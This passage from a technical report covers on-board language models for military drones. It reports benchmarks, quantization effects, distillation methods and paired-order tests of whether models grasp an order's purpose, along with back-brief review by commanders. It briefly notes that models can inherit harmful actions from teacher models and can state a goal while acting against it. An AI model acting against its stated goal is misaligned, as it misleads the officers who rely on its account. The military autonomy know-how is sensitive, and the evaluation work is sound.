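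The size of language model that a drone can carry has also grown quickly. In 2023, Miller and Lohn wrote that even the smallest LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, used up the capacity of many powerful data-centre chips. NVIDIA now lists models of up to 8 billion parameters for its $249 Orin Nano kit. Much of the change comes from quantization, which cuts the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 GB to 3.5 GB.

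### Twenty-four configurations, 2,000 drone decisions

A model that fits within the vehicle's limits may still make poor decisions. In November 2026, Michelson and colleagues tested small models on UAVBench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about drone missions. In one question, a fixed-wing drone flies a search-and-rescue pattern near an airport, with a crosswind that strengthens with height, poor satellite positioning and a 30% battery reserve. The model has to pick one of seven actions. The action marked correct is to drop to 60 metres and adjust the spacing of the search lines. Climbing to 180 metres would break the 150-metre ceiling, and descending to 25 metres would break the 30-metre floor. Returning at once is also marked wrong, though it sounds sensible.

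The researchers ran 24 configurations on an Apple M2 Pro Mac, each on the same 2,000 questions. Twenty configurations came from 11 ordinary generative models, nine of which ran at both 16 and 4 bits. These models had to answer by writing a single letter. The other four configurations were decision models, which return a probability for each listed option instead of writing text. The researchers did not train the models for the task. Random guessing would score 14.3%, and always answering C would score 25.3%.

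These are the results for the generative models:

| Model | Accuracy at 16 bits | Accuracy at 4 bits | Change in points | Peak memory at 4 bits | Median time at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 5.05% | 0.00% | −5.05 | 0.4 GB | 0.14 s |
| SmolLM2 360M | 12.60% | 7.15% | −5.45 | 0.7 GB | 0.11 s |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 36.45% | 16.45% | −20.00 | 1.7 GB | 0.36 s |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.00% | 14.00% | −6.00 | 0.7 GB | 0.09 s |
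| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43.55% | 38.50% | −5.05 | 1.7 GB | 0.29 s |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61.80% | 53.60% | −8.20 | 2.5 GB | 0.58 s |
| Qwen2.5 7B | not run | 66.15% | – | 4.9 GB | 1.30 s |
| LFM2 2.6B | 69.60% | 68.35% | −1.25 | 2.2 GB | 0.50 s |
| Granite 4 H Micro | 56.50% | 55.15% | −1.35 | 4.2 GB | 0.71 s |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.20% | 60.90% | +0.70 | 2.5 GB | 0.58 s |
| Gemma 3n E4B | not run | 70.20% | – | 5.1 GB | 0.75 s |

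Quantization lowered the scores of LFM2 and Granite only slightly, and Llama's small gain could easily be chance. SmolLM2 1.7B lost 20 points and fell below the score for always answering C. A designer therefore can't assume that a model will keep its published 16-bit score after compression. The conversion can also break a model. The researchers' first 4-bit version of Gemma produced invalid numbers, which could have been mistaken for the output of a weak model. A corrected conversion gave the best generative score in the test.

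Within a family, larger models did better, but the choice of family mattered as much. LFM2 matched Qwen2.5 7B within the margin of error, although Qwen2.5 7B is almost three times its size. In a separate timing test, LFM2 was 2.57 times faster and used about 55% less memory.

Quantization cut LFM2's peak memory by 60% but its median time by only 8%. These models had almost nothing to write, so they spent nearly all their time reading the question, and reading speed depends on calculation speed. A drone that has to write a whole tasking would benefit more from quantization, but it would also take longer than these models did.

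All the decision models except the smallest beat every generative model. GLiDE 0.4B scored 66.30%, GLiDE 0.8B 73.15%, Liquid d1 2B 74.75% and H2O Lightning 4B 77.65%. It is unclear how much of this advantage comes from the models themselves, because the decision models can't give an answer outside the list and had different prompts, software and precision. Michelson and colleagues propose a fairer test, which would read off the probability that each generative model gives to each of the seven letters.

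Most of the generative models tested date from 2024 and 2025. The test did not include Gemma 4 E4B, which NVIDIA now suggests for the Orin Nano, so the scores probably understate what the best small generative models can do today.

### The same model on another computer

A Mac is much more powerful than most drone computers, so Michelson and colleagues repeated part of the test on a Qualcomm RB3 Gen 2, a robotics development board with about 5.6 GB of usable memory. Both machines ran the same 4-bit model files, which were in a different format from those in the Mac tests above. LFM2 scored 69.30% on the Mac and 68.30% on the board, and Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 41.10% and 41.05%. On the board, LFM2 took a median of about 6.3 seconds per question and Qwen2.5 about 4 seconds, both roughly 12 times slower than on the Mac.

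Although the totals are similar, LFM2 gave different answers on the Mac and the board to 224 of the 1,999 questions it processed, about one in nine. The Mac's answer was right and the board's wrong on 79 of these, and the reverse happened on 59. On the other 86, both answers were wrong.

*Computing on the Fly*, a workshop report on drone computing by Butler, Stewart and colleagues (2026), warns that AI models may produce different outputs for identical inputs, which undermines the usual ways of verifying software. The results from the RB3 are a little more encouraging. When Michelson and colleagues reran 20 of the changed questions for each model three times on each machine, the answers stayed the same on each machine but differed between the two. Small rounding differences are the likely cause, although the researchers did not trace them.

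If a laptop produces the back-brief before launch, the operator may approve an interpretation that differs from the drone's, even if both computers run the same model file. The operator should check the tasking that the drone's own computer produces. Tests of the model should also run on that computer, with the software it will use in flight.

The decision models were much harder to move:

| Decision model | Median time on the Mac | Result on the RB3 |
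|---|---|---|
| GLiDE 0.4B | 0.15 s | The board's software could not compile it |
| GLiDE 0.8B | 0.25 s | The export tool lacked an operation the model needs |
| Liquid d1 2B | 0.47 s | Conversion shifted its probabilities past a preset limit, so the researchers stopped |
| H2O Lightning 4B | 1.02 s | It ran, at about 16.8 s a question |

The smallest model failed and the largest ran, so size did not predict these failures. H2O needed several workarounds. The board's software limited each block of graphics memory to about 270 MB, but one part of the model needed about 520 MB, so that part had to run on the slower main processor. Adding up the model's total memory needs would not have revealed this limit. The failures involved particular Qualcomm software and export tools, and the researchers suggest trying a Jetson next.

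H2O answered 80 of 100 questions correctly on each machine, and its answers matched on 97. But on 32 questions, the probability of at least one option differed by more than 0.01 between the machines, and the largest difference was 0.17. If a drone is allowed to act only when a probability exceeds a set threshold, a difference that large could decide whether it acts.

At 17 seconds per question, H2O would be fast enough for the patrol drone. But the board was not processing a camera feed or running navigation during the timing tests, and the researchers did not measure its energy use. Butler and colleagues warn that heat and automatic changes in a chip's clock speed make response times vary. Michelson and colleagues saw no slowdown in their timed runs, though one temperature sensor reached 91°C during LFM2's full test. A planner like the one Sinha and colleagues built requires a figure for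 the longest possible wait, which would need to be measured on a hot, busy computer.

### Choosing an option and thinking of one

A UAVBench question describes the drone's situation in words, gives the limits as numbers and lists seven possible actions. A model that answers well can compare options against stated limits. That skill is useful, but a model interpreting a commander's order must first work out the limits and options itself.

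At minute 20 of the patrol flight, the model has no list of options to choose from. It has to think of taking a second look from a distance and judge whether the order allows it. LFM2's 68.30% therefore doesn't measure how often it would interpret the patrol order correctly, and is probably higher than that rate, since recognising a sensible option is usually easier than thinking of one.

The benchmark also leaves out sensor errors and the consequences of an action. The answers it marks as correct reflect its authors' judgement and don't prove that an action would be safe in flight. Scores vary widely across its ten types of reasoning. Gemma 3n scored 47% on one and 95% on another, so an overall score can hide a serious weakness.

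Staff could work around these gaps by writing the decision model's options before launch. They might list "continue the search", "photograph from 300 metres to the side" and "return and report", and the model would choose among them in flight. This would be more flexible than a fixed preset, and a person could review every option in advance. It would still fail when nobody had listed the right action. Training a small model to produce taskings itself is one way to address that gap.

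### When today's best models might fit on a drone

According to *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a 2026 paper from the AI policy research institute GovAI, more capable models need computers that are much larger and heavier and use much more power. GovAI expects armies to get sophisticated autonomy first by running models on computers off the vehicle and on small numbers of large, expensive vehicles, while cheap, mass-produced drones carry more limited models. It also finds that the most capable models are too slow for many fast drone tasks, though interpreting the patrol order is not one of them.

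GovAI estimates that models as capable as today's best will not fit on most drones for at least one to three years. The estimate assumes that current hardware constraints and trends in model efficiency continue. It covers only whether a drone could physically carry such a model, not whether the model would be fast or reliable enough in use.

Memory is the main obstacle to running a large model such as Qwen3-235B-A22B, which had the highest score in UAVBench's original results, 83.55%. Its 235 billion parameters need about 118 GB at 4 bits, which would barely fit on a Jetson Thor. Speed is less of a problem, because the model uses only 22 billion of its parameters for each token. Thor could generate at most about 25 tokens per second with it, close to the Orin Nano's maximum with an 8-billion-parameter model.

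On this benchmark, H2O Lightning 4B, whose 8-bit weights need about 4 GB, scored 77.65% on the Mac. In the original results, GPT-5 Chat scored 80.15% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 76.75%. The scoring rules differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model that fits on an 8 GB computer can now nearly match large models from 2025 at choosing among listed options.

NVIDIA (2026) claims more broadly that today's small and medium models have reached the accuracy of last year's largest. NVIDIA sells the computers that run these models, so it has an interest in making this claim. A "medium" model may also be too large for a small drone. NVIDIA suggests Qwen3.8-27B for the AGX Orin and Thor, and this model's weights need 13.5 GB at 4 bits. The company's next entry-level computer, the Jetson Orin Nano 2, is due in the first half of 2027. It will be twice as fast as its predecessor but will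 still have 8 GB of memory, so progress on the smallest drones will have to come mostly from better models.

One year therefore looks plausible for narrow decisions, and for drones that can carry a larger computer. For open-ended interpretation on small drones, three years seems safer to plan for, because the evidence that small models have caught up comes mostly from tests with fixed answers. By the time a drone can carry the best model of 2026, the ground station will probably have a better one.

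### What a captured drone gives away

A drone that flies into a jammed area may not come back, and whoever finds it can examine its computer. In July 2026, a Russian attack drone killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and investigators found an unencrypted Jetson Orin in the wreckage. Ukrainian officials said they could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code for choosing which objects to attack, according to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), which draws on *New York Times* reporting. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, also reports that the code was readable.

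That drone used object-recognition software. A drone with a language model could reveal more because its order is in plain language. Anyone who read the patrol order would learn that six soldiers were missing near the quarry and that a recovery team was coming tonight. A drone carrying only a finished tasking from the ground station would reveal a search area, a description of about six people on foot and a landing point, which is still damaging but doesn't disclose the recovery team.

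Someone who captures a drone gains little from its model's weights if the model is public, but if an army has trained the model further, the captor gets a working copy to test for scenes or messages that mislead it. Every other drone with the same weights would share any weakness found until the army replaced those weights.

The risk of theft also limits which models designers can obtain. GovAI notes that leading American AI companies keep their weights private and may refuse to let their models run in combat zones because an enemy could steal them. Designers can use open-weight models instead, but GovAI says the best of these come from China, which the U.S. military may not want to rely on.

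Encryption helps if the key isn't stored next to the data. Operators could load the key at launch into memory that goes blank when the power fails, so that little could be read from a crashed drone. But a computer that restarted in mid-air would also lose access to its model and its order. The computer has to decrypt the data to use it, so anyone who captured a drone while it was still running might read some of it.

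Operators can also load less information, for example by leaving the recovery team out of the patrol order so that a captured drone would not reveal the rescue. But the model would then lack the main reason for a second look at the five people under the trees, which is that a team has to set out tonight.

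## Distilling a small model and testing how it reads vague orders

Most small language models plan badly for robots without training for it. In a June 2025 test, Llama-3.2-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, completed about one robot mission in seven, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o completed nearly all. Distillation closed most of that gap. But the missions were errands such as "inspect the desk" and "find my dog", so success on them is weak evidence that a model would understand the patrol order, whose purpose restricts how the drone may carry it out.

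### How PRISM trains a small planner

In *Distilling On-device Language Models for Robot Planning with Minimal Human Intervention*, Ravichandran, Hounie and colleagues (2025) ran that test on PRISM, their method for replacing the large model in an existing robot planner with a small one. The developers list the robot's possible actions and specify the format in which it describes its surroundings. GPT-4o produces all the training data, so nobody has to write examples or build a simulator.

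The main test used SPINE, a planner for robots that explore partly unknown places. SPINE can tell a robot to go to a region, map or explore that region, or inspect an object, and it can end the mission with an answer to the user. It describes a place as a graph of regions and objects that shows which regions connect and where each object is visible from.

PRISM first has GPT-4o invent scenarios, each with a fictional place in SPINE's format and tasks to do there. One example is a seaside boardwalk that has benches, food stalls and a lamppost, with 25 tasks. The prompt forbids tasks that name specific objects, so that the planner has to work out which objects matter. Software checks the format and prompts GPT-4o again if it is wrong.

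The software then hides a random part of the graph from the planner. GPT-4o, now acting as the planner, proposes an action, and the software reveals whatever a robot would have seen after taking it. In one boardwalk task, the user asks whether a lamppost lights any of the benches. The visible part of the graph includes the lamppost but no route to it. GPT-4o maps its surroundings, discovers another stretch of boardwalk, goes there, finds two benches by the lamppost and answers yes.

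PRISM then validates each run, keeping it only if GPT-4o marks the task as finished within a set number of steps. It does not check whether the answer was right or whether the robot behaved sensibly along the way.

In the last stage, fine-tuning, the small model learns to reproduce GPT-4o's actions from the surviving runs. For SPINE, Ravichandran and colleagues used 3,200 examples and trained with LoRA, which keeps the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to add to them. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the correction can have as few as 6 million parameters. Developers can merge it into the weights after training so that it doesn't slow the model down.

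Masking and validation both seem to matter. The full method succeeded on ten of eleven tasks, compared with seven without masking and five without validation. The model trained without masking failed when a mission needed many rounds of looking and replanning, as a drone's search for a patrol does. The model trained without validation copied GPT-4o's occasional mistake of repeating an action that had already failed. With so few tasks, the three-task difference for masking could be due to chance.

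### What the small model learns to copy

Fine-tuning minimises this quantity:

- Loss = (1/N) × Σᵢ Σₜ −log p(aᵢᵗ | sᵢ, hᵢᵗ)

Here N is the number of runs, i indexes the runs, and t indexes the steps within a run. The task is sᵢ, hᵢᵗ is everything the planner had seen and done before that step, and aᵢᵗ is the action GPT-4o chose. The small model assigns that action probability p, and the penalty at each step grows as p falls. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 when p is 90% and 2.3 when p is 10%.

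This formula doesn't account for whether the plan served the user's purpose. Suppose GPT-4o plans a practice version of the patrol flight, flies low over people in hiding to count them, and reports success. Validation keeps the run because it finished, and training teaches the small model to do what GPT-4o did. Training would penalize a small model that tended to keep its distance.

Ravichandran and colleagues expect their models to inherit harmful behaviour from the source model, because earlier work involving three of the researchers showed that even leading models can produce harmful robot actions. They suggest adding separate safeguards or building safety into the training objective.

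Another weakness of copying is that every history in the training data comes from the large model, so when the small model makes a mistake, it may land in a situation that training never covered. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the small model act and the teacher grade its actions. *Generalizing Agentic Robotics via Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies the idea to robot agents with several teachers. This training should help a model recover from its own errors, but it still grades the model against the teachers' reading of an order.

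### Explicit and vague orders

Ravichandran and colleagues applied PRISM to three planners. SayCan sorted blocks and bowls with a simulated robot arm, and LLM-Planner did simulated household chores.

| Planner | Untrained Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-3B after PRISM | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPINE | 13.54% | 92.00% | 98.07% |
| SayCan | 10.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLM-Planner | 1.76% | 15.54% | 16.49% |

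The distilled model reached at least 93% of GPT-4o's score with every planner, but with SayCan both models failed half the tasks. A designer should therefore test the large model on the intended kind of order before distilling it, because even a perfect copy of a model that handles those orders poorly will handle them poorly too.

The SPINE paper also compared explicit orders, such as "inspect the desk", with vague ones, such as "find me a place to work". Mapping tasks required the robot to gather information about objects. Exploration tasks also required it to find out where it could go.

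| Task | Untrained Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-3B after PRISM | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit mapping | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Vague mapping | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| Explicit exploration | 0% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Vague exploration | 0% | 75% | 83.3% |

Vague wording lowered the distilled model's score by 10 points on mapping and 12.5 on exploration. It lowered GPT-4o's score by almost 17 points on exploration but did not change it on mapping. These differences are unreliable because the test had only 45 tasks, 15 of which involved exploration. If about half of those 15 were vague, a single task would change the score on vague exploration orders by around 13 points. The jump from 0% to 75% or more on vague orders is much too large to be chance, but the test is too small to show how far the distilled model trails GPT-4o.

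Lim, Sun and colleagues (2026) made a bigger comparison with *PRISM*, a household benchmark unrelated to the distillation method of the same name. It has 120 tasks with explicit orders, 90 with vague remarks such as "I'm tired", and 90 long tasks involving several objects. GPT-5.2 scored 91.7% on explicit orders and 72.2% on vague ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, went from 81.7% to 68.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of the weakest tested, went from 66.7% to 70.0%. All seven models scored between 65.6% and 72.2% on the vague remarks, so the large models lost most of their lead. But on the long tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 80.0% and Flash Lite 20.0%.

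This suggests that long missions hurt small models more than vague wording does. The comparison is not conclusive, because the vague tasks were easier in that each took place in a single room, while 38% of the explicit tasks required the robot to move between rooms. The small models in this test also ran in the cloud, and a drone might not be able to run them on board.

Another doubt is that some of the measured error on vague orders may just be disagreement with whoever wrote the benchmark's answers. One common error was sending the robot to a sofa instead of a bed when the user said "I'm tired", but many tired people would be happy with a sofa.

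### How quickly the distilled model answered

Ravichandran and colleagues timed 60 queries to the distilled model and 60 to GPT-4o under each of two network conditions. Over a good wired connection, GPT-4o took 3.64 seconds on average. When the researchers added 200 milliseconds to the round trip to imitate a satellite link or a mesh of radios, it averaged 4.90 seconds. The increase was more than six times the added delay, probably because each query involves several exchanges between the robot and the server. The distilled model's response time was within 0.2 seconds of GPT-4o's wired time and varied less.

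These times come from a ground vehicle carrying an Nvidia RTX 4000 Ada, a graphics card made for desktop workstations. The researchers also flew a drone with a Jetson Orin NX, a much weaker computer, but published no latency test for it. The result therefore shows that a distilled model can match a cloud model's speed on a robot big enough to carry a workstation card.

### Ro-SLM, a model that writes flight code

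Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ro-SLM*, distilled a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, to write short programs that fly a drone. They began with 203 generated instructions, such as flying a square or a figure of eight. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the matching code and revised its errors, and people helped to correct 53 of the harder programs. GPT-5.1 then reworded the instructions to sound more natural, which gave 598 pairs of instruction and code. The researchers trained the model on 492 of them.

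They tested the model in a flight simulator on 44 simple tasks of one or two actions and 20 complex ones. A task counted as a success only if every movement was right.

| Model | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 9.1% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on simple tasks only | 90.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on complex tasks only | 0% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on both (Ro-SLM) | 97.7% | 70% |
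| o4-mini, one attempt | 100% | 75% |
| o4-mini with repeated correction | 100% | 90% |

Ro-SLM completed one fewer task on each set than its teacher, single-attempt o4-mini, but on the four hardest tasks it succeeded twice and o4-mini once. Wang and colleagues attribute this advantage to human corrections, which gave the small model better examples than o4-mini produced alone.

The model trained only on simple tasks failed every complex task. The one trained only on complex tasks also failed every simple task, including "Fly 5 meters up, then fly 4 meters down", even though it had learned to fly patterns made of many such moves. A small model seems to learn the kinds of order in its training data and little else. If that data never includes an order whose purpose should change the plan, a designer has no reason to expect the model to handle one.

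After supervised training, the researchers added reinforcement learning, in which GPT-5.1 rewarded code that would make the drone behave correctly. This extra training changed neither success rate, so nearly all of the improvement came from the supervised examples. The finished model needs about 16 GB of memory, and a quantized version would need to be tested separately.

### Why a right answer is weak evidence about intent

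Wang and colleagues also tested Ro-SLM on the more natural wording. GPT-5.1 reworded the instruction to fly 5 metres up and 4 down as an inspection of a warehouse wall, in which the drone climbs 5 metres to check a ventilation duct and descends 4 to look at an access panel. Ro-SLM succeeded on 93.2% of the reworded simple tasks and 75% of the complex ones.

The rewriting prompt required the new order to call for exactly the same movements as the old one, so a model could ignore the wall, the duct and the panel and still get full marks. The test therefore can't show whether the model understands an order's purpose. Training on such pairs might even teach the model that the purpose never affects what the drone should do.

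The vague SPINE orders are better, because the planner has to infer an action from a need. For "I want a shady place to read", it has to connect shade with trees. In another order, the user mentions a laboratory tour for children and asks whether anything nearby is dangerous, so the purpose affects what counts as a danger. But none of the listed orders would defeat its own purpose if carried out literally. *Chat with UAV* (2025) also tested "implicit requests", such as one from a user who wants watermelon and doesn't know where it is. These requests leave out the action, but once the model has guessed it, there is no obstacle to carrying it out.

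The patrol order is harder in a different way. Flying low over the people under the trees is the easiest way to follow it, but a model has to infer that this works against the flight's purpose.

Benchmarks for software agents have a similar gap. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) points out that most measure whether the agent completed a goal, and few test whether it follows standing rules when a request invites it to break them. That benchmark puts the rules in a long document and checks the result against many criteria. Allowing one missed criterion roughly doubled the leading models' scores, so agents often missed only one requirement. On the patrol flight, that could be the requirement that keeps the patrol hidden.

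### Late-2026 results with newer small models

The most relevant training result comes from *SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, October 2026), which trained newer small models to plan under limits, using only examples in which the limit mattered. A conventional planner first solved each problem without the limit. The researchers then added a limit, such as tightening one nut before another, and kept the problem only if the original plan broke the limit and another plan could satisfy it.

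To see what this filter was worth, they trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on three equally large sets of examples:

| Training examples | Full success | Reached the goal | Share of goal-reaching plans that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 3.5% | 17.5% | 80.0% |
| Limits that mattered in half the cases | 53.0% | 56.0% | 5.4% |
| Limits that always mattered | 59.0% | 59.5% | 0.8% |

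The model trained on the set without limits broke those limits in four out of five plans that reached the goal, even though its instructions stated them. Training on either of the sets with limits prevented most of these violations. The advantage of the strictest filter is less certain, because the margins of error for the two success rates overlap.

Reinforcement learning then raised success to 70.5% for Qwen3-4B, 74.0% for Llama-8B and 76.0% for Qwen3-14B. The reward was higher for a plan that stayed within the limits but missed the goal than for one that reached the goal by breaking a limit. The patrol's commander would face the same choice, and might accept breaking a limit if someone in the patrol were dying.

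GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, two far larger models, scored 26.5% and 31.0% on the same test without special training. They almost never broke a stated limit. Most of their plans failed because an action was impossible at that point, so the comparison mainly reflects practice with this kind of puzzle. The puzzles involve stacking blocks, ferrying cars and similar tasks, and the instructions state every limit, but the patrol model would have to infer that staying hidden rules out circling overhead.

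Xu and colleagues also ran the models on a Jetson AGX Orin. At 4-bit precision, the models took a median of 16 to 22 seconds to produce a plan, which was fast enough for the patrol drone. Qwen3-4B wrote 4.3 tokens per second, although the size of its weights and the Orin's memory bandwidth would allow about 100. Better inference software could probably make it much faster.

Unstated limits are much harder to handle, even for the best models. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on two versions of 64 software and research tasks. One version spelled out every requirement, and the other left most of them for the model to discover from the project's files and records. The success rates of eight leading models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower on the incomplete version. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 64.1% to 10.9%.

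Even with full instructions, the small open models in that test, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B, completed 0% and 1.6% of the tasks. Most of the failed runs the researchers examined ended with the model repeating identical actions or running out of context. The tasks were long programming jobs, much harder to carry out than a drone tasking, so the scores don't measure how the same models would read the patrol order. They do show why a test of intent needs a version with everything spelled out. Without one, a tester can't tell whether a model misunderstood the order or was unable to carry it out.

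### Paired orders for the patrol flight

A better test would give the model two orders that are identical except for their purpose, and put the drone in the same situation each time. For the patrol flight, both orders could share this text:

> A patrol of six has missed two radio checks. It was last reported near the quarry north of the river. Find it, and report its location and whether anyone is hurt. Choose your own route. Be back at the launch point before dark.

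One order adds "Purpose: bring the patrol home tonight before the enemy finds it." The other adds "Purpose: bring the patrol home from this exercise before the cold harms anyone." Both leave out the original ban on giving away the patrol's position, because a model could obey that ban without understanding the reason for it.

At minute 20, the drone finds five people under trees. If the patrol is hiding, the drone should stay away from them, perhaps taking a picture from the side as it continues its search. If the patrol is cold and lost on an exercise, the drone should descend, count the people and look for injuries. Being seen would help, since people who know help is coming are more likely to stay put. A model that ignores the purpose will produce the same tasking in both cases, and one will be wrong.

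The tester should count a success only when the model gets both orders in a pair right. A model that always keeps its distance would score 50% if orders were scored separately but 0% if they were scored in pairs. A model that chose between the two responses at random would score 25% in pairs.

*Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) tests robot arms on the same principle, using pairs of goals that share a starting scene and differ in one respect. After each run, software checks the result against every goal in the scene, including the one the robot received. In the patrol test, this would distinguish a drone that carried out the plan for the wrong purpose from one that did something that served neither purpose.

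Two more versions of the order help to explain a failure:

| Version | What the drone should do at minute 20 | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol hiding from the enemy | Look from a distance, without circling | The model ignored the purpose |
| Patrol cold on an exercise | Go down and check for injuries | The model is cautious whatever the purpose |
| Patrol hiding, in different words | The same as for the hiding patrol | The model depends on certain phrases |
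| Patrol hiding, with distance and height limits written out | The same as for the hiding patrol | The model can't turn even a clear order into a good tasking |

The reworded version follows *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026), which gave robot models three wordings for each of twelve goals while keeping the scene and desired result fixed. The version with written limits follows Liu and colleagues.

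The tester should also run each version with an accurate written description of the scene instead of the photograph. Lim and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 succeeded on 74% of household tasks when software gave it an exact list of the visible objects, and on 62% when another model had to identify them from images. If the patrol model succeeds with the description but fails with the photograph, it needs a better camera or better vision, and more training on orders won't help much.

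### Scoring answers that have no single key

Several taskings could be right for the hiding patrol. The drone might photograph the people from the east or the west, or mark the place and come back later. An answer key with one entry would reject most of these, so officers should agree before the test on what any acceptable tasking must do and must avoid. If they can't agree on a case, that case is a poor test of a model, and the commander's order may need rewriting.

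*MA-Bench* (2026) applies this approach to higher-level military planning. Twenty models wrote mission-analysis briefs for ten scenarios, and an AI judge graded them against criteria from experts. The researchers checked the judge's grading against the judgments of qualified planners. A patrol test could rely less on an AI judge, because a simulator can measure how close the drone came to the people, whether it circled and when it got home.

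*Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) scores ten battlefield commands in two ways. The strict score requires every action to be exactly as specified, while the more flexible score uses an AI judge to account for the mission's intent and context. Reporting both is sensible because a large gap between them means that the result depends heavily on the judge. The judge should be a different model from the teacher used in distillation, which may accept misreadings that the small model learned from it.

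Whether the model noticed the conflict also matters. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) records which action a model takes when its instructions conflict, and separately whether it flags the conflict, hedges or stays silent. On the patrol drone, a flag could trigger a fallback behaviour or mark the decision for staff to examine after the outage. But a flag should not raise the score of a bad tasking. SPINE's planner, for example, writes down its main goal before each plan, and a model could write "keep the patrol hidden" and then fly the drone straight over the patrol. For this reason, Ramos Silva and Burke judged their drone missions from flight evidence, never from the model's own account.

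A useful test needs many different pairs. Ro-SLM's 70% on complex tasks was 14 successes out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate between about 48% and 85%. With 100 pairs and 80 successes, the range would be about 71% to 87%. Running the patrol pair 100 times would show how consistent the model is on that pair, but not whether it can read other orders. The test therefore needs other missions, such as delivering supplies to a village that must not seem to be taking sides, or inspecting a bridge while people are sheltering underneath.

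### Training on the same kind of pair

If the distilled model fails, its designers can add paired orders to the training data and keep other pairs for testing. PRISM's scenario generator could generate these pairs, and a filter like the one Xu and colleagues used could discard those in which one plan suits both purposes. Such a filter would be needed because PRISM's own validation accepts any run that finishes.

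The large model should take the test first. If it fails many pairs, people will have to correct its plans before the small model is trained on them, as Wang and colleagues did for their harder programs. At two minutes each, checking 1,000 taskings would take one officer about 33 hours, which is very little work for a model that will fly on hundreds of drones.

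## Interpreting at the ground station with a person checking

When a large model at the ground station interprets an order before launch, the person checking it needs to see the model's interpretation next to the planned route. A map of waypoints shows where the drone will go but not why. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that if software misreads an instruction, the planner will faithfully pursue the wrong task. The route may still look sensible, so the map alone may not reveal the mistake.

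### From the order to an approved tasking

The procedure is based on the back-brief used in human command. The model drafts a tasking from the order, the map and all the other information at the ground station. It also writes a short statement of the purpose, each limit, and how each limit changes the plan. The reviewer, ideally the commander who gave the order, corrects the statement, and the model redrafts until the reviewer approves. Staff then add branches, which are if-then rules for events they can foresee. A plan checker tests the whole package, and the operators load it onto the drone by cable.

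De Cubber and Doroftei (2026) describe a similar drone control system in *Human-Friendly Control of Drones and Drone Swarms Using Natural Language*. It builds tasks from predefined actions and reports its interpretation back to the operator.

For the patrol flight, a model's first back-brief might look like this:

| Words in the order | The model's reading | Effect on the tasking |
|---|---|---|
| "near the quarry north of the river" | Within 1 km of the quarry | Search box around the quarry |
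| "Do nothing that would give away its position" | Keep the drone's own position hidden | Fly at 30 metres, behind the trees; send nothing by radio until landing |
| "whether anyone is hurt" | Look for people lying down or being carried | Photograph every group |
| "before dark" | Before sunset | Land by sunset |

The second reading is wrong because the model interpreted "its" as the drone's position, when the commander meant the patrol's. At 30 metres, the drone would fly noisily over the people it was looking for, and it could not report until it landed. The commander can spot the mistake in the table within seconds, but it would not show on a map, because the search box is right, the drone returns in time and the route breaks no airspace rule.

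The table exposes the mistake because it replaces the pronoun with a noun and states a consequence. A back-brief that repeated "do nothing that would give away its position" would have looked correct. Designers can require the model to avoid pronouns and name at least one thing each limit changes.

They also have to make sure the back-brief matches the tasking. One precaution is to have a second model write the back-brief from the finished tasking, without seeing the order. If that back-brief omits the requirement that the patrol stay hidden, the tasking probably doesn't protect the patrol.

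### Branches for events that staff can foresee

Each branch needs a trigger that ordinary software on the drone can detect, such as a head count from the object detector or the time since the last message. "If the situation looks dangerous" won't do, because something would have to interpret it. The patrol drone might carry these:

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| No message from the ground for 60 seconds | Continue the search and store the pictures |
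| Detector reports four to eight people | Take one picture from 300 metres to the side, mark the place, continue the search |
| Nobody found by minute 22 | Search along the river on the way home |
| Wind above the drone's limit | Go home |
| Time or battery down to what the return needs | Go home |

At minute 20, the five people under the trees trigger the second branch because the staff allowed for a slightly wrong count. The drone takes its picture from the side, without flying over anyone and without using a language model. A designer justifying an on-board model should compare it with branches like these, not with a simple instruction to return.

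Suppose one of the five hears the drone, runs into the open and waves a jacket. No branch covers this, so the drone continues its search pattern in plain view, and the soldier keeps waving while it is in sight. This is within the rules, but the drone's presence is giving away the patrol's position. A person watching would probably send it out of sight at once. After the flight, the staff can add a branch for waving, but that won't help with the next event they didn't foresee.

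More branches also mean more conflicts, since two triggers can occur together. For example, the wind may rise just as the drone finds somebody. Five branches form ten pairs that could conflict, and ten branches form 45. The reviewer has to decide which branch takes priority in each pair. A fixed ranking, with safety and the return home at the top, keeps this manageable but will sometimes favor the wrong branch.

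### Spoken commands with a closed list

While the link still works, an operator may want to change the drone's task by voice, with little time for a full back-brief. Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, deal with this by restricting what the model can output. Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition software, transcribes the command. Rnj1, a small language model running on a local computer, then extracts an intent, a target, any details such as a place, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

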